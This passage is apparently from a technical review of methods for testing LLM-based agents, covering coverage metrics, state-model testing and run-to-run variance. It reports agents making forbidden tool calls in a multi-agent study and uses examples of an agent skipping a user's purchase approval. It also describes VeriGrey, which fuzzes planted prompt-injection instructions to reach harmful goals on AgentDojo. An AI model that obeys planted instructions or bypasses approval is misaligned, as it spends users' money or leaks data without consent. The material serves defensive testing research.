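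*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests at BMW and Amazon Web Services. One test uses an assistant for drivers. The assistant greets the customer and runs a vehicle diagnosis with scripted replies, then the real model takes over and has to book an appointment for winter tyres. The test checks the recorded tool calls and their arguments and ignores the wording of the agent's answers, which makes it easier to repeat in other languages.

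The coverage report for this assistant gives a total of 96%, which combines statements and branches. The tests ran 135 of the 136 statements and took 14 of the 20 branches, so branch coverage alone was 70%. Kohl and colleagues say their methods made it faster to find the causes of failures, but give no measurements of the benefit.

Scripting also turns the model's reply from something the tester observes into something the tester sets. The tester can therefore treat features of the reply as factors:

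| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Tool calls in the reply | one, several |
| Tool name | known, unknown |
| Arguments | complete, one missing, one of the wrong type |
| Result of the previous call | success, error |

These factors have 24 configurations, and six tests are enough to cover every pair of values. Scripted tests take almost no resources to run, so the tester may as well run all 24. By NIST's condition, the 24 tests execute every branch that depends only on these four factors.

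The scripts have to follow the same rules as real replies. Xiong and colleagues describe a test that left out a required part of a tool call and expected the harness to cope in a way that nobody had promised. Such a test fails without revealing a real bug. Kimi Code avoids much of this trouble with reusable code for building realistic scripts. OpenClaw lacks such organised support, so its developers have to assemble much of this code for each new test. Their tests cover 57% of the lines that depend on model output.

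### Generating harness tests automatically

Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, which finds code that depends on model output and that no test has run. It then has a language model write a test for that code. The language model receives guidance on keeping replies and histories realistic, and can look up the definitions of the objects it needs. In two hours per project, the generated tests raised average line coverage of code that depends on model output by 26 percentage points, and branch coverage by 25.

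The researchers then ran HarnessTester on recent versions of the agents, targeting 100 functions in each codebase. They checked the failures by hand and counted 122 real bugs, 88 of them new. Developers have confirmed 69 of the new bugs. The language model cost about $82, or 67 cents per bug, not counting the researchers' time.

One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Its harness saves a history of each run and is supposed to mask passwords and other secrets. It masked secrets in simple lists but not in lists inside other lists, so some secrets remained readable in the saved file. Tests that covered every branch could still have missed this bug, because a list that contains a number takes the same branch as a list that contains another list. A test with a number would pass because numbers need no masking.

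HarnessTester also missed most of the bugs in a harder trial. The trial used 250 bugs that developers had already fixed and that the tests of the time could not detect. HarnessTester received the location of each bug but no description, and it detected 43 (17%). The best general-purpose test generators detected two, and a version of HarnessTester without the guidance on realistic setups detected 15.

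### Measuring coverage of an agent's actions

Even complete branch coverage of the harness would be a poor measure of the variety in an agent's behaviour. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may run the same harness code whether it reads a file or overwrites one. The model's output determines which it does, and no branch in the harness represents the choice. Huo and colleagues add that code coverage does not capture how agents delegate work, use memory and change their environment.

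Bhardwaj's AgentAssay therefore measures coverage from trajectories as well as from the agent's configuration. It has five measures:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Tools | Tools used ÷ tools available |
| Decision paths | Different sequences of actions and tools seen ÷ estimated number possible |
| States | 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of different simplified states seen and λ is the number expected |
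| Boundaries | Extreme parameter values tried ÷ extreme values listed |
| Models | Language models tested ÷ language models the agent should support |

The overall score is the geometric mean of the five measures (the fifth root of their product), so a zero in any one makes the overall score zero. Testers can calculate the scores from stored trajectories without running the agent again.

The measures for tools, boundaries and models are easy to interpret because each divides by the length of a known list. Full coverage can also be easy to reach. One long run in which the browsing agent used all its tools would give 100% tool coverage, even if the agent used them badly.

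The score for states depends heavily on λ, the number of states the tester expects. If the tests reach 50 states, the score is 63% when the tester expects 50 and 86% when the tester expects 25. Bhardwaj acknowledges that testers can estimate λ only by testing. Bhardwaj also reports no coverage scores from the experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how these measures behave in practice.

### Estimating the paths nobody has seen

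The denominator for path coverage is the hardest to determine because it is the number of paths the agent could take. Bhardwaj suggests two ways to obtain it. The first is to list every route through the agent's declared workflow, up to a maximum length. This can work for an agent with a fixed workflow, but the browsing agent has about 3.8 × 10^21 possible sequences of 20 actions, so its path coverage would always be practically zero.

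The second way is to estimate the number with Chao1, a formula that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984. Ecologists use it to estimate how many species live in an area, including those they haven't seen. *STADS* (2018) applies the same idea to software testing, with paths or statements in place of species. If many paths have appeared only once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared at all.

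The estimated total number of different paths is d + f₁²/(2f₂), where d is the number of different paths seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice.

Suppose the browsing agent's runs show 40 different paths, of which 24 appear once and six appear twice. The formula estimates 24²/(2 × 6) = 48 unseen paths, for a total of 88. Path coverage is 40/88, or 45%.

Finding a new path can lower the coverage score. If the next run follows a new path, there are 41 paths, 25 of them seen once. The estimated total rises to about 93, and coverage falls to 44%. If the next run repeats a path seen once before, the estimated total falls to about 78, and coverage rises to 51%. A tester who rewards higher scores would therefore prefer the run that found no new path. Bhardwaj notes that new paths can lower the score, but that the effect fades as testing continues.

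The 45% is also probably too high. The formula is right when all paths are equally likely. If each path then appears μ times on average, the shares of paths seen zero times, once and twice are about e^(−μ), μe^(−μ) and (μ²/2)e^(−μ). Squaring the second share and dividing by twice the third gives e^(−μ), the share of unseen paths.

When some paths are much rarer than others, the formula underestimates the number of unseen paths. Common paths appear many times and contribute little to f₁ or f₂, while very rare ones mostly go unobserved. In the example, ten paths appeared three or more times, but only about one would have if all 88 were equally likely. This suggests that some paths are rarer than others, so the true total is likely to be above 88 and the true coverage below 45%.

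The error can be very large when trajectories are long. If 50 runs all follow different paths, f₂ is zero and the formula divides by zero. A standard correction replaces f₁²/(2f₂) with f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), which gives an estimated total of 1,275 paths and coverage of 4%. The estimate would be the same if the agent had two trillion possible paths, because 1,275 is the highest total this formula can give for 50 runs.

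The formula also assumes that each run is an independent sample of the same behaviour, so repeating the same shopping tasks can't show how many paths would appear with forum tasks or a new model. *STADS* reports that accuracy depends strongly on how evenly the species are distributed and how complete the sample is. Liyanage and colleagues doubt that the assumptions behind such estimates hold for real programs. They propose checking the estimates on artificial programs with a known number of reachable parts. They also propose grouping the same test results in different ways, which should barely change a reliable estimate.

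### Using new tool sequences to guide a search

A tester can use path coverage without knowing how many paths exist, by checking only whether each run does something new. Greybox fuzzing, a common way to find security bugs in ordinary software, does this by randomly changing an input, keeping any version that makes the software take a new branch, and changing those versions further.

Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to find planted instructions that agents will follow. Their tool, VeriGrey, records the sequence of tool calls in each run. If a planted instruction fails but produces a new sequence, VeriGrey keeps it and has a language model write variants. The model writes more variants if the run included a new tool or a new transition from one tool to another.

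The researchers tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, messaging, travel and banking environments. For each of 97 user tasks, VeriGrey had up to 100 runs to achieve a list of harmful goals. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the model, it achieved 70.7% of the goals on average. Without feedback from tool calls, it achieved 59.6%.

Feedback helped most with the hardest goals, raising the success rate from 21.6% to 43.3%. These goals usually take several steps. A failed attempt that completes some of them may produce a new tool sequence that the search can build on.

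VeriGrey outperformed a simpler search by a larger margin, 33 points, but it also used a better method for rewriting the planted instructions. The 11.1-point difference is therefore the fairer measure of what tool sequences contribute, though it comes from a single, older model, and the researchers switched off the feedback only on this benchmark.

### When two trajectories count as the same path

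Every figure for path coverage depends on a rule for deciding when two trajectories are the same. Bhardwaj compares the types of action and the names of the tools, in order, and ignores the arguments. Zhang and colleagues include the arguments. Four short runs of the browsing agent show how much this matters:

| Run | Actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | search, open page, read email, send email to the user |
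| 2 | search, open page, read email, send email to a stranger |
| 3 | search, open page, open another page, read email, send email to the user |
| 4 | read email, search, open page, send email to the user |

The same four runs can count as anything from one path to four:

| Rule | Runs that count as the same | Number of paths | Is run 2 separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent used | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | no |
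| Order of tools, with immediate repeats merged | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | no |
| Exact order of tools | 1 and 2 | 3 | no |
| Exact order of tools and all arguments | none | 4 | yes |
| Order of tools, with repeats merged, and whether the email goes to the user or a stranger | 1 and 3 | 3 | yes |

If the email contains private information, run 2 is the serious failure. Most of the rules, including the one that uses the exact order of tools, fail to separate it from other runs. Including all the arguments does separate it, but would also separate two runs that differ only in the spelling of a search term. Almost every trajectory would then be unique, and Chao1 works worst in that case. The last rule keeps only the argument that matters for email leaks, so it suits a tester worried about those. A tester worried about purchases would need to keep the price or the shop instead.

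Testers can also measure coverage of a written list instead of counting paths. *Skill Coverage* (2026) does this for the skills that agents load, using the constraints stated in a skill's instructions as the list. A constraint counts as covered if the trajectory contains evidence that the agent either obeyed it or broke it, since either way the test has exercised it. The paper uses a language model for the labelling, after checking the model's labels against those of two people.

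Kahani and Bagherzadeh's list of permitted tool uses and handovers works similarly. It also includes the agents a run can reach and the tools each agent may not use. Lists like these have a known length, so discovering a new path can't lower the score. But a tester using one would notice the stranger's address in run 2 only if someone had written a rule about who may receive email.

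## Deriving tests from a model of states and transitions

Path coverage of an agent's trajectories can't be measured reliably, because nobody knows how many paths the agent could take. Model-based testing avoids this problem by starting from a diagram of states and transitions. The tester derives tests from the diagram and can measure exactly how much of it the tests cover. But the diagram has to be correct, and it assumes that the current state contains everything that affects what happens next.

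### States, transitions and transition pairs

A purchase by the browsing agent makes a small example. To keep the diagram simple, the basket holds only one item.

| Transition | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Add | browsing | basket |
| Remove | basket | browsing |
| Check out | basket | awaiting approval |
| Approve | awaiting approval | ordered |
| Refuse | awaiting approval | basket |
| Time out | awaiting approval | cancelled |

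The agent adds, removes and checks out. The user approves or refuses, and the request times out if the user does neither. Three common criteria ask for increasingly thorough tests:

| Criterion | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| All states | add, check out, approve | add, check out, time out |
| All transitions | add, remove, add, check out, refuse, check out, approve | add, check out, time out |
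| All transition pairs | add, check out, refuse, remove, add, check out, approve | add, remove, add, check out, refuse, check out, time out |

Each criterion needs at least two tests here, because a purchase ends as either ordered or cancelled. A transition pair is two transitions that can happen one directly after the other. The number of pairs at each state is its number of incoming transitions multiplied by its number of outgoing ones. That gives 1 × 1 for browsing, 2 × 2 for the basket and 1 × 3 for awaiting approval, a total of eight.

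The tests for all transitions include seven of these pairs, but not the one in which a removal follows a refusal. Suppose the harness is meant to discard a refused order when the agent removes the item, but mistakenly keeps the order. If the agent then adds a cheaper item and checks out, the user's approval applies to the old order. The first test for all transition pairs would reveal this fault if the oracle checks which item the shop sold.

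### Testing a forbidden transition

None of these tests checks whether the agent can go straight from basket to ordered, because the diagram has no such transition. If the agent could, it would spend the user's money without approval. Testers call an unintended route like this a sneak path. The five states and six actions make 30 combinations. The diagram allows six of them, so the other 24 should have no effect.

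The route from basket to ordered therefore needs its own test. The tester can script the model's replies, as in the earlier test of the harness's approval check, to fill the basket and immediately send the shop's final order request. Another version uses the real model and a shop page with a "buy now" button to find out whether the agent attempts the purchase.

Industrial evidence suggests that sneak-path tests are worth the effort. Holt, Briand and Torkar (2014), in *Empirical evaluations on the cost-effectiveness of state-based testing*, tested control software with 26 real faults from a field study. Tests derived from the permitted behaviour could not detect 11 of the faults, but sneak-path tests detected all 11.

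In the same study, a less detailed state model cut the cost of testing by 85% and reduced fault detection by 24% to 37%. A less precise oracle cut the cost by only 13% and detected 67% of the faults. Testers of agents might accept a simpler model and spend the money saved on repeated runs, but they have little reason to use a less precise oracle.

Tests derived from a state model need to be combined with other tests. *Assessing and improving state-based class testing* reports three experiments on object-oriented code and concludes that, in most cases, state-based tests alone are unlikely to catch most of the faults.

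### What the W-method guarantees

A transition can produce the right response and still leave the system in the wrong state. The W-method, which Chow and M. P. Vasilevskii developed independently in the 1970s, checks for this. Each test puts the system in a known state, tries one or more actions there, and ends with a sequence whose responses identify the resulting state. W is the set of these sequences.

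In the purchase example, a single action, "approve", can be enough to identify which of the five states the shop was in. The shop might reply that the basket is empty, that nobody has checked out, that it has now placed the order, that it had already placed it, or that the order is cancelled, and each reply corresponds to one state.

The method requires an upper limit on the number of states in the real system. If the system stays within that limit and passes every test, its responses to every possible sequence of actions, however long, will match the diagram. Without a limit, no finite set of tests could guarantee this, because a faulty system could behave correctly for as many steps as the longest test and then go wrong (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024, *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*).

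To see why the limit helps, suppose the shop has at most two hidden states besides the five in the diagram. Every hidden state is then at most two actions away from a state that the tester knows how to reach. The tests try every sequence of two actions from each known state, follow each with every possible third action, and identify where it leads. With six actions and *e* hidden states, this takes at most 5 × 6^(*e* + 1) tests:

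| Hidden states allowed for | Maximum number of tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 180 |
| 2 | 1,080 |
| 3 | 6,480 |
| 5 | 233,280 |

Each additional hidden state multiplies the number by six, because there are six possible actions. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) attributes this exponential growth to the sequences that search for hidden states, and describes these sequences as unavoidable.

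Vaandrager and Melse consider a low limit unrealistic, because one extra yes/no variable can double the number of states. For example, if the shop remembered whether the user had ever refused an order, each of the five states could have a second version, and the tester would need 233,280 tests to allow for the five extra states.

Their paper proves a stronger guarantee, which depends on how many actions it takes to reach the hidden states from the known ones and not on how many hidden states there are. In the example, a refusal leads to the second version of the basket, and all the other hidden states are at most two actions further on. Allowing for three extra actions is therefore enough, which takes 6,480 tests. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) extends the W-method's guarantee to a wider class of automata.

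Running thousands of scripted tests is practical for a shop's software or for a harness, where the same input normally gives the same response. The method fits a language model poorly, because the model can respond differently to the same input and there is no useful limit on the number of contexts it might be working from.

The W-method is also too strict for an agent that has several acceptable ways to continue. Input–output conformance, or ioco, which Jan Tretmans developed in the 1990s, suits such an agent better. It requires that after any sequence of events in the model, the system's next response is one the model allows at that point, and it counts doing nothing as a response.

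After a refusal, for instance, the model might allow the agent to remove the item, ask a question or check out again. An agent that always removes the item conforms, even though it never uses the other options, but one that places the refused order violates the model. A single run can reveal such a violation, but no number of successful runs proves that an agent conforms.

### A graph of tools and handovers

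Some agents have a state diagram because their harness uses one to control the work. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes an agent for engineering simulations that generates modelling operations, verifies them, refines them if a check fails, and verifies them again. A tester can exercise these transitions by scripting the checks to pass or fail. But the diagram doesn't describe how the agent reasons or which tools it calls within each state.

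Other agents at least have declared tools and permissions. Kahani and Bagherzadeh turn these into a graph for multi-agent systems. Their program reads the code of systems built with OpenAI's Agents SDK and draws agents and tools as points, connected by lines that represent permitted tool uses, forbidden tool uses and handovers between agents.

In an airline's customer service system, for example, a triage agent passes each request to an agent that answers common questions or to one that books seats. Each of those two has its own tool and can hand the conversation back to the triage agent. The graph has three agents, two permitted tool uses, four forbidden ones and four handovers, which makes 13 items to cover.

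This is simpler than a state diagram. It has no equivalent of "basket" or "awaiting approval", so it can't express a rule that approval must come before an order. Four criteria apply to it:

| Criterion | What the tests must show |
|---|---|
| Agents | Every agent that a request can reach has run |
| Permitted tools | Every agent has used each of its permitted tools |
| Forbidden tools | Every ban has faced a test that left explicit evidence, such as an attempted call or a refusal |
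| Handovers | Every declared handover has happened |

A language model writes the request for each item as an ordinary user might, without naming the tool or agent. Stand-in tools record every call. After a failure, the language model receives information about what happened and tries again, for up to five attempts in total.

In one case, the target was a handover from a general assistant to a Spanish-speaking one. The first request was in Spanish, and the general assistant answered in Spanish instead of handing over. The handover happened on the fourth attempt, when the request was for a reply in Spanish or a connection to someone who could help in Spanish.

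### Results on ten systems

Kahani and Bagherzadeh tested ten systems with 49 agents and 47 tools. Their results fall into three groups:

| Systems | Permitted tool uses exercised | Handovers exercised | Forbidden calls provoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with every tool at most one handover away | 7 of 7 | 9 of 9 | 2 of 11 |
| Three with a coordinator and several specialists | 19 of 23 | 14 of 20 | 13 of 186 |
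| The other three | 19 of 35 | 8 of 12 | 8 of 51 |
| Total | 45 of 65 | 31 of 41 | 23 of 248 |

The paper's abstract gives the totals mentioned earlier, 54 of 75 tool uses and 36 of 48 handovers. The lower figures are more reliable because they match the results for the individual systems and the stated total of 403 items.

Distant targets were harder to reach because one request has to cause several handovers in a row, and any agent on the way can answer it or send it elsewhere. The language model that writes the requests also isn't given the route. If each necessary handover had a 30% chance of happening, independently of the others, and revising the request didn't help, five attempts would reach a target one handover away 83% of the time, two away 38% of the time, and three away 13% of the time.

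Distance doesn't explain every miss. Some coordinators chose a different specialist whose role overlapped with the intended one. Also, 11 of the 20 missed tool uses were in one investment research system. Many of its "tools" were handovers that the test program couldn't call as tools, so these misses reveal a mistake in the graph and are weak evidence about the agents.

The forbidden calls are failures of the agents, even though the stand-in tools refused them and no harm followed. In a financial research system, the planning agent tried to do the verification itself when asked for one complete answer with verification. The total of 23 is too low because it includes only calls by the agent each test targeted. The airline system's count was zero, for example, although its triage agent tried to use a forbidden tool during a test of the seat-booking agent.

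Kahani and Bagherzadeh used GPT-4.1 mini both to write the requests and to control the agents, and they ran each evaluation once. The results therefore don't show how much coverage would vary between repeated runs. In the Spanish example, the second request also asked for a fluent speaker if necessary, but the assistant answered in English. The new wording may have caused the later handover, or the agent may have behaved differently by chance.

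A request that works once may also fail when a tester reuses it. If a request has a 20% chance of causing a handover, a tester who tries it five times has a 67% chance of seeing at least one handover and counting it as covered. If someone then adds the request to a set of regular tests, four out of five runs will miss the handover on average.

Graph coverage does not measure the quality of the answers. In a small additional test, a tool returned malformed data, and the agent sometimes turned it into a plausible-looking reply. The automatic check accepted these replies because it required only an attempted call, no crash and a reply without raw error messages.

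### Models of a site or a set of tools

The model can also describe the agent's environment. For an online shop, the states might be its pages and the transitions its links and buttons. For a set of tools, the state includes the data that earlier calls have created or changed.

*Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to test how well language models chain calls to other programs. Its tool, StateGen, builds a program one call at a time, tracking the available data to determine which calls are valid at each step. It gives priority to calls that use the result of an earlier call in a combination it hasn't tried yet. Language models then turn the finished program into written instructions, and the model under test has to write a program that does the same thing.

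The researchers applied StateGen to a service that stores user sessions, a library for calculations with arrays of numbers, and a set of speech tools. They measured coverage as the number of different pairs of consecutive calls, divided by the square of the number of available calls. The session service has five calls and therefore 25 possible pairs. StateGen covered more pairs, and did so faster, than a version that chose valid calls without this guidance. GPT-4.1 did much worse than either when it wrote the programs by itself.

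The final benchmark has 120 tasks, which people checked by hand. GPT-4.1 solved 56% of them, the most of the five models in the study, all of which are now old. Huang and colleagues don't report whether higher coverage revealed more errors. They also measure coverage on StateGen's own programs, and a model that solves a task differently may never make the same pairs of calls.

Huang and colleagues had to build the state model for each application by hand. Language models could do some of this work, but the evidence so far comes from older ones. In *Structure- and Event-Driven Frameworks for State Machine Modeling with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the best result from a single prompt, an F1 score of 0.70. F1 combines the share of the output that is correct with the share of the required elements it includes, and the language models lost points mostly by leaving elements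 out. These omissions matter because testing misses more faults when the state model is poor, as *Designing FSMs Specifications from Requirements with GPT 4.0* (2026) points out.

### Letting a language model write the tests

Once the diagram exists, a language model can also write the tests. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Large Language Models*, Sanli, Kilincceker and Cetinkaya (2026) gave five language models the diagrams of a traffic light, a processor, the banking site Parabank and a test-management platform. They compared the tests with those from GraphWalker, a tool that follows paths through a diagram until it has covered everything.

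Claude Opus 4.5 did best, covering 96.3% of the transitions with an average of 300 steps per diagram. GraphWalker's more efficient setting covered all the transitions in 524 steps, but neither GraphWalker setting in the comparison searches for the shortest tests. Conventional algorithms can calculate a shortest route through every transition of a connected diagram, which would be a harder standard to beat.

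The study's figure of 100% transition coverage for Claude's Parabank tests is also generous, because only 46 of the 225 tests passed. When a test contained an impossible step, the evaluation program jumped to a known state and kept counting transitions from there. A tester would have to repair the failing tests before running them on the real site.

The results varied widely between models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered none of the processor's transitions. Sanli and colleagues ran each combination only once and didn't measure how many faults the tests would find. Language models seem more useful for drafting a diagram than for finding routes through it, since ordinary programs already find those routes without mistakes.

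### Learning the model from trajectories

If nobody has drawn a diagram, a program can build one from recorded runs. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues did this for 12 public datasets in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026). Their program creates a starting state and one state for each kind of action. An agent that has just searched is in the state "search", whatever it did before. The program adds a transition wherever one kind of action directly followed another. The resulting models had 7 to 43 states.

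Covering the transitions in a learned model is much more manageable than covering every path. The researchers found 1,730 different paths in 2,000 runs of SWE-agent, which repairs software, but the learned model has only 25 states and 51 transitions. They calculate that if each transition appears in at least 1% of runs, 693 independent runs give a 95% chance of seeing all 51.

A new language model may not require a completely new diagram. For three sets of customer-service tasks, Cho and colleagues built separate diagrams for four language models and found that the diagrams shared most of their structure. The tools and tasks seem to determine much of the diagram, although the evidence comes from a single family of benchmarks.

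A serious weakness of learned models as a basis for tests is that they describe what an agent has done, not what it should do. If the recordings include several unapproved purchases, the transition from basket to ordered will look as legitimate as any other. If they include only one, the transition may be missing from the model, because the program usually deletes transitions that occur only once. Testers need to compare the learned model with the rules and keep the rare transitions.

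Covering every learned transition may also reveal few failures. Cho and colleagues tried to recognise failed runs by how well their transitions fitted the model, and did no better than guessing. Their predictions were much better when they also used details such as error rates, message lengths and how often the agent visited each state. Failed runs evidently follow mostly the same transitions as successful ones, so a set of tests could cover the whole diagram without triggering a failure.

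### When the current state leaves out the history

All these diagrams assume that the current state determines what can happen next, or at least how likely it is. This assumption may not hold for agents, because the harness passes the model a record of earlier steps, which can affect its next action. Two runs may both be in the state "basket" even though only one of the agents has read a comment telling it to skip approval. Testing checkout in the run without the comment would still count as coverage for both.

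Cho and colleagues measured how much earlier actions help to predict the next one. The table gives the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

| Dataset | No history | Last action known | Last two known | Last three known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 2.16 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SWE-smith | 1.98 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mind2Web | 1.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

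In SWE-agent's runs, knowing the last action halves the uncertainty about the next one, and also knowing the action before it removes a quarter of what is left. The second action has a smaller effect in SWE-smith, another software dataset. For Mind2Web, a dataset of web tasks, the increase in uncertainty from 0.74 to 0.79 must be an estimation error, because extra information can't make the next action less predictable on average.

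These figures give some support to simple diagrams, but they cover only the names of actions. They can't show the effect of a sentence the agent read 12 steps earlier, which matters most for planted instructions.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) offers a way to check the assumption. It fits two models to the same trajectories, one that uses only the current state and one that also uses the previous state. It compares them with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. If the model that also uses the previous state scores better, the states leave out important information.

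In simulations, this check accepted all 30 sets of runs in which only the current state mattered, and rejected all 15 in which the previous state mattered too. A check that compared only how long successful runs took rejected none of those 15. The paper doesn't apply the method to the raw trajectories of real agents. A comparison that looks only one state further back could also easily miss the influence of something much earlier.

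A learning program can also look for hidden states itself. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) recorded an agent trying to break into 12 deliberately vulnerable computers, 20 times each. A language model sorted the actions and results into categories. The program then merged points in different runs only if what followed them looked statistically similar, so two states can have the same label but different histories. With only 20 runs, behaviour that occurs 5% of the time would appear about once, too rarely to justify a separate state.

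A tester who already suspects that a particular earlier event affects the agent's behaviour can test this directly. Suppose the browsing agent reaches the basket by adding an item in 100 runs and by having an order refused in another 100. If it never tries to skip approval after adding an item but does so in 12 of the runs with a refused order, "basket" should be split into two states. The diagram then has six states and eight transitions, because the agent can remove the item or check out from either version of the basket.

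This works for a few important facts, but not for everything in the context. Ten independent yes/no facts could turn the original five states into 5 × 2^10 = 5,120. Including the full history would satisfy the assumption completely, but almost every run would then have its own states, so the tester could learn nothing about one run from a test of another.

Developers can instead limit what the model receives. In *LLM4Cov* (2026), an agent writes tests for hardware designs using its current program and the latest simulator output, without the raw history of earlier attempts. A browsing agent would need a fuller summary, including the user's instructions and any approvals. If that summary also includes text from web pages, a hostile comment can still pass from one state to the next.

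## Repeating runs, judging them and tracing a failure to its cause

Engineers usually run a test of ordinary software once, because the program will do the same thing next time. Agents vary from run to run, so a single run of a row in a covering array is weak evidence, whether it passes or fails.

### How much repeated runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses on the 500 software repair tasks of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They ran the whole benchmark ten times in each of 12 set-ups, for a total of 60,000 task runs. Within a set-up, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can still change the output.

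The totals hide larger differences between tasks:

| Agent | Tasks solved in an average run | Solved at least once in five runs | Solved in all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in the nano-agent harness | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

DeepSWE-preview therefore had mixed results on about 37% of the tasks. If it had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, it would solve 88% of them at least once in five runs and fewer than 1% all five times. The agent must instead be nearly certain to solve some tasks and nearly certain to fail others, with its results varying mostly on the tasks in between.

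Other studies also found that results vary between runs more for some tasks and models than for others. In *ContractBench* (2026), 86.6% of 733 model-task pairs gave the same result in every run, and most of the variation came from a few tasks that depend on timing. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same outcome in all three runs on 93% of database tasks, compared with 78% to 79% for two other models. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that results vary most on long tasks that involve several applications. One model scored 0.80 and 0.10 in two runs of the same task.

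A tester could save money by running every row a few times and repeating only those with mixed results, but would miss rare failures. A row that fails 5% of the time has a 77% chance of passing five runs in a row.

Newer models are still inconsistent between runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task. Agents that could solve a task often failed in some runs, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents chose similar kinds of action in each run but varied the order, so a tester will see more variety when counting orders or paths than when counting tools.

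*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared 1,140 runs of older models on 19 short tasks. Tool sequences had an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, while arguments had an average agreement of 0.69. Differences in arguments had no clear link to failure, perhaps because many were only different search phrases or date formats. They would matter more in a task where the argument decides whether an email goes to the user or a stranger.

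### Choosing between more rows and more repeats

If a row fails with probability *p* in each run, it passes *n* independent runs with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance, a tester needs:

| Failure rate per run | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

For low rates, the number is about 3 divided by the failure rate.

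With a budget of about 900 runs, the browsing agent's tester could run a 16-row pairwise array 59 times (944 runs) or a 64-row array of all triples 14 times (896 runs). At Bhardwaj's frontier prices, either would cost roughly $4,500 to $14,000. The chances of seeing a failure are quite different:

| What triggers the failure | Failure rate with that trigger | 16 rows, 59 times | 64 rows, 14 times |
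|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of site and task | 5% | 95% | 94% |
| One triple of site, task and text route | 20% | 25% | 96% |
| One triple of site, task and text route | 5% | 24% | 51% |

The larger array is almost as good for pairs because it tests each pair of site and task 56 times. The smaller array includes only 16 of the 64 triples.

The 64-row plan is therefore the better choice here, unless each test situation takes a lot of work to set up.

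Pairs of on/off settings need fewer repeats. A pair appears in about four rows of a 16-row array on average, so running the array 15 times tests it about 60 times. A tester concerned only with on/off settings could therefore use 240 runs instead of 944.

These calculations assume that one run doesn't affect the next. Bhardwaj warns that some providers reuse stored answers for identical inputs, which makes an agent look more consistent than it is. A provider may also update the model during the tests. The tester also has to clear the browsing agent's memory and restore the websites between runs.

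### What zero failures means

If a row's true failure rate were 5% or higher, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 59 runs. If the row does pass them all, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. In general, the upper limit after *n* clean runs is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*. After 14 clean runs, the limit is still 19%.

If all 944 runs of the 16-row array pass, the average failure rate across the rows is below 0.32% with the same confidence. The limit for any one row is still about 5%, because one bad row has little effect on the average. The average also gives every row equal weight, while users may spend most of their time in one or two configurations.

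### Pass, fail and inconclusive verdicts

Most teams will tolerate some failures in ordinary tasks, such as a search that finds nothing useful. Bhardwaj's AgentAssay lets the tester choose a minimum success rate, then calculates a 95% confidence interval for the agent's true rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

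With a minimum of 85%, an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs may need many of them to pass:

| Successful runs | Approximate interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% | inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | just over 85% to 93% | pass |

A tester can often stop sooner by checking the evidence after every run. AgentAssay does this with the sequential probability ratio test, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 80%, with at most a 5% chance of failing a good agent and a 10% chance of passing a bad one. The test tracks the ratio of the results' probability under the 80% rate to their probability under the 90% rate. The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2.

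The agent passes when the ratio falls to about 0.105 and fails when it reaches 18. Twenty straight successes are enough to pass, and five straight failures are enough to fail. Offsetting one failure takes about six successes, so an agent with a success rate between 80% and 90% may need a long series of runs.

In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing needed 22 runs on average instead of 100. But the agents passed every run, so the results don't show how quickly the test would detect a real fall in the success rate. The experiments also didn't include very long tasks or deliberate attacks.

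Bhardwaj reports a 100% saving for a method that analyses stored trajectories instead of running the agent. The method can check old runs against a new rule, but it can't test a new version of the agent, which has no stored trajectories. Another method summarises each run's tools, steps and length. It detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while pass/fail tests detected none. No run failed, so these changes weren't failures.

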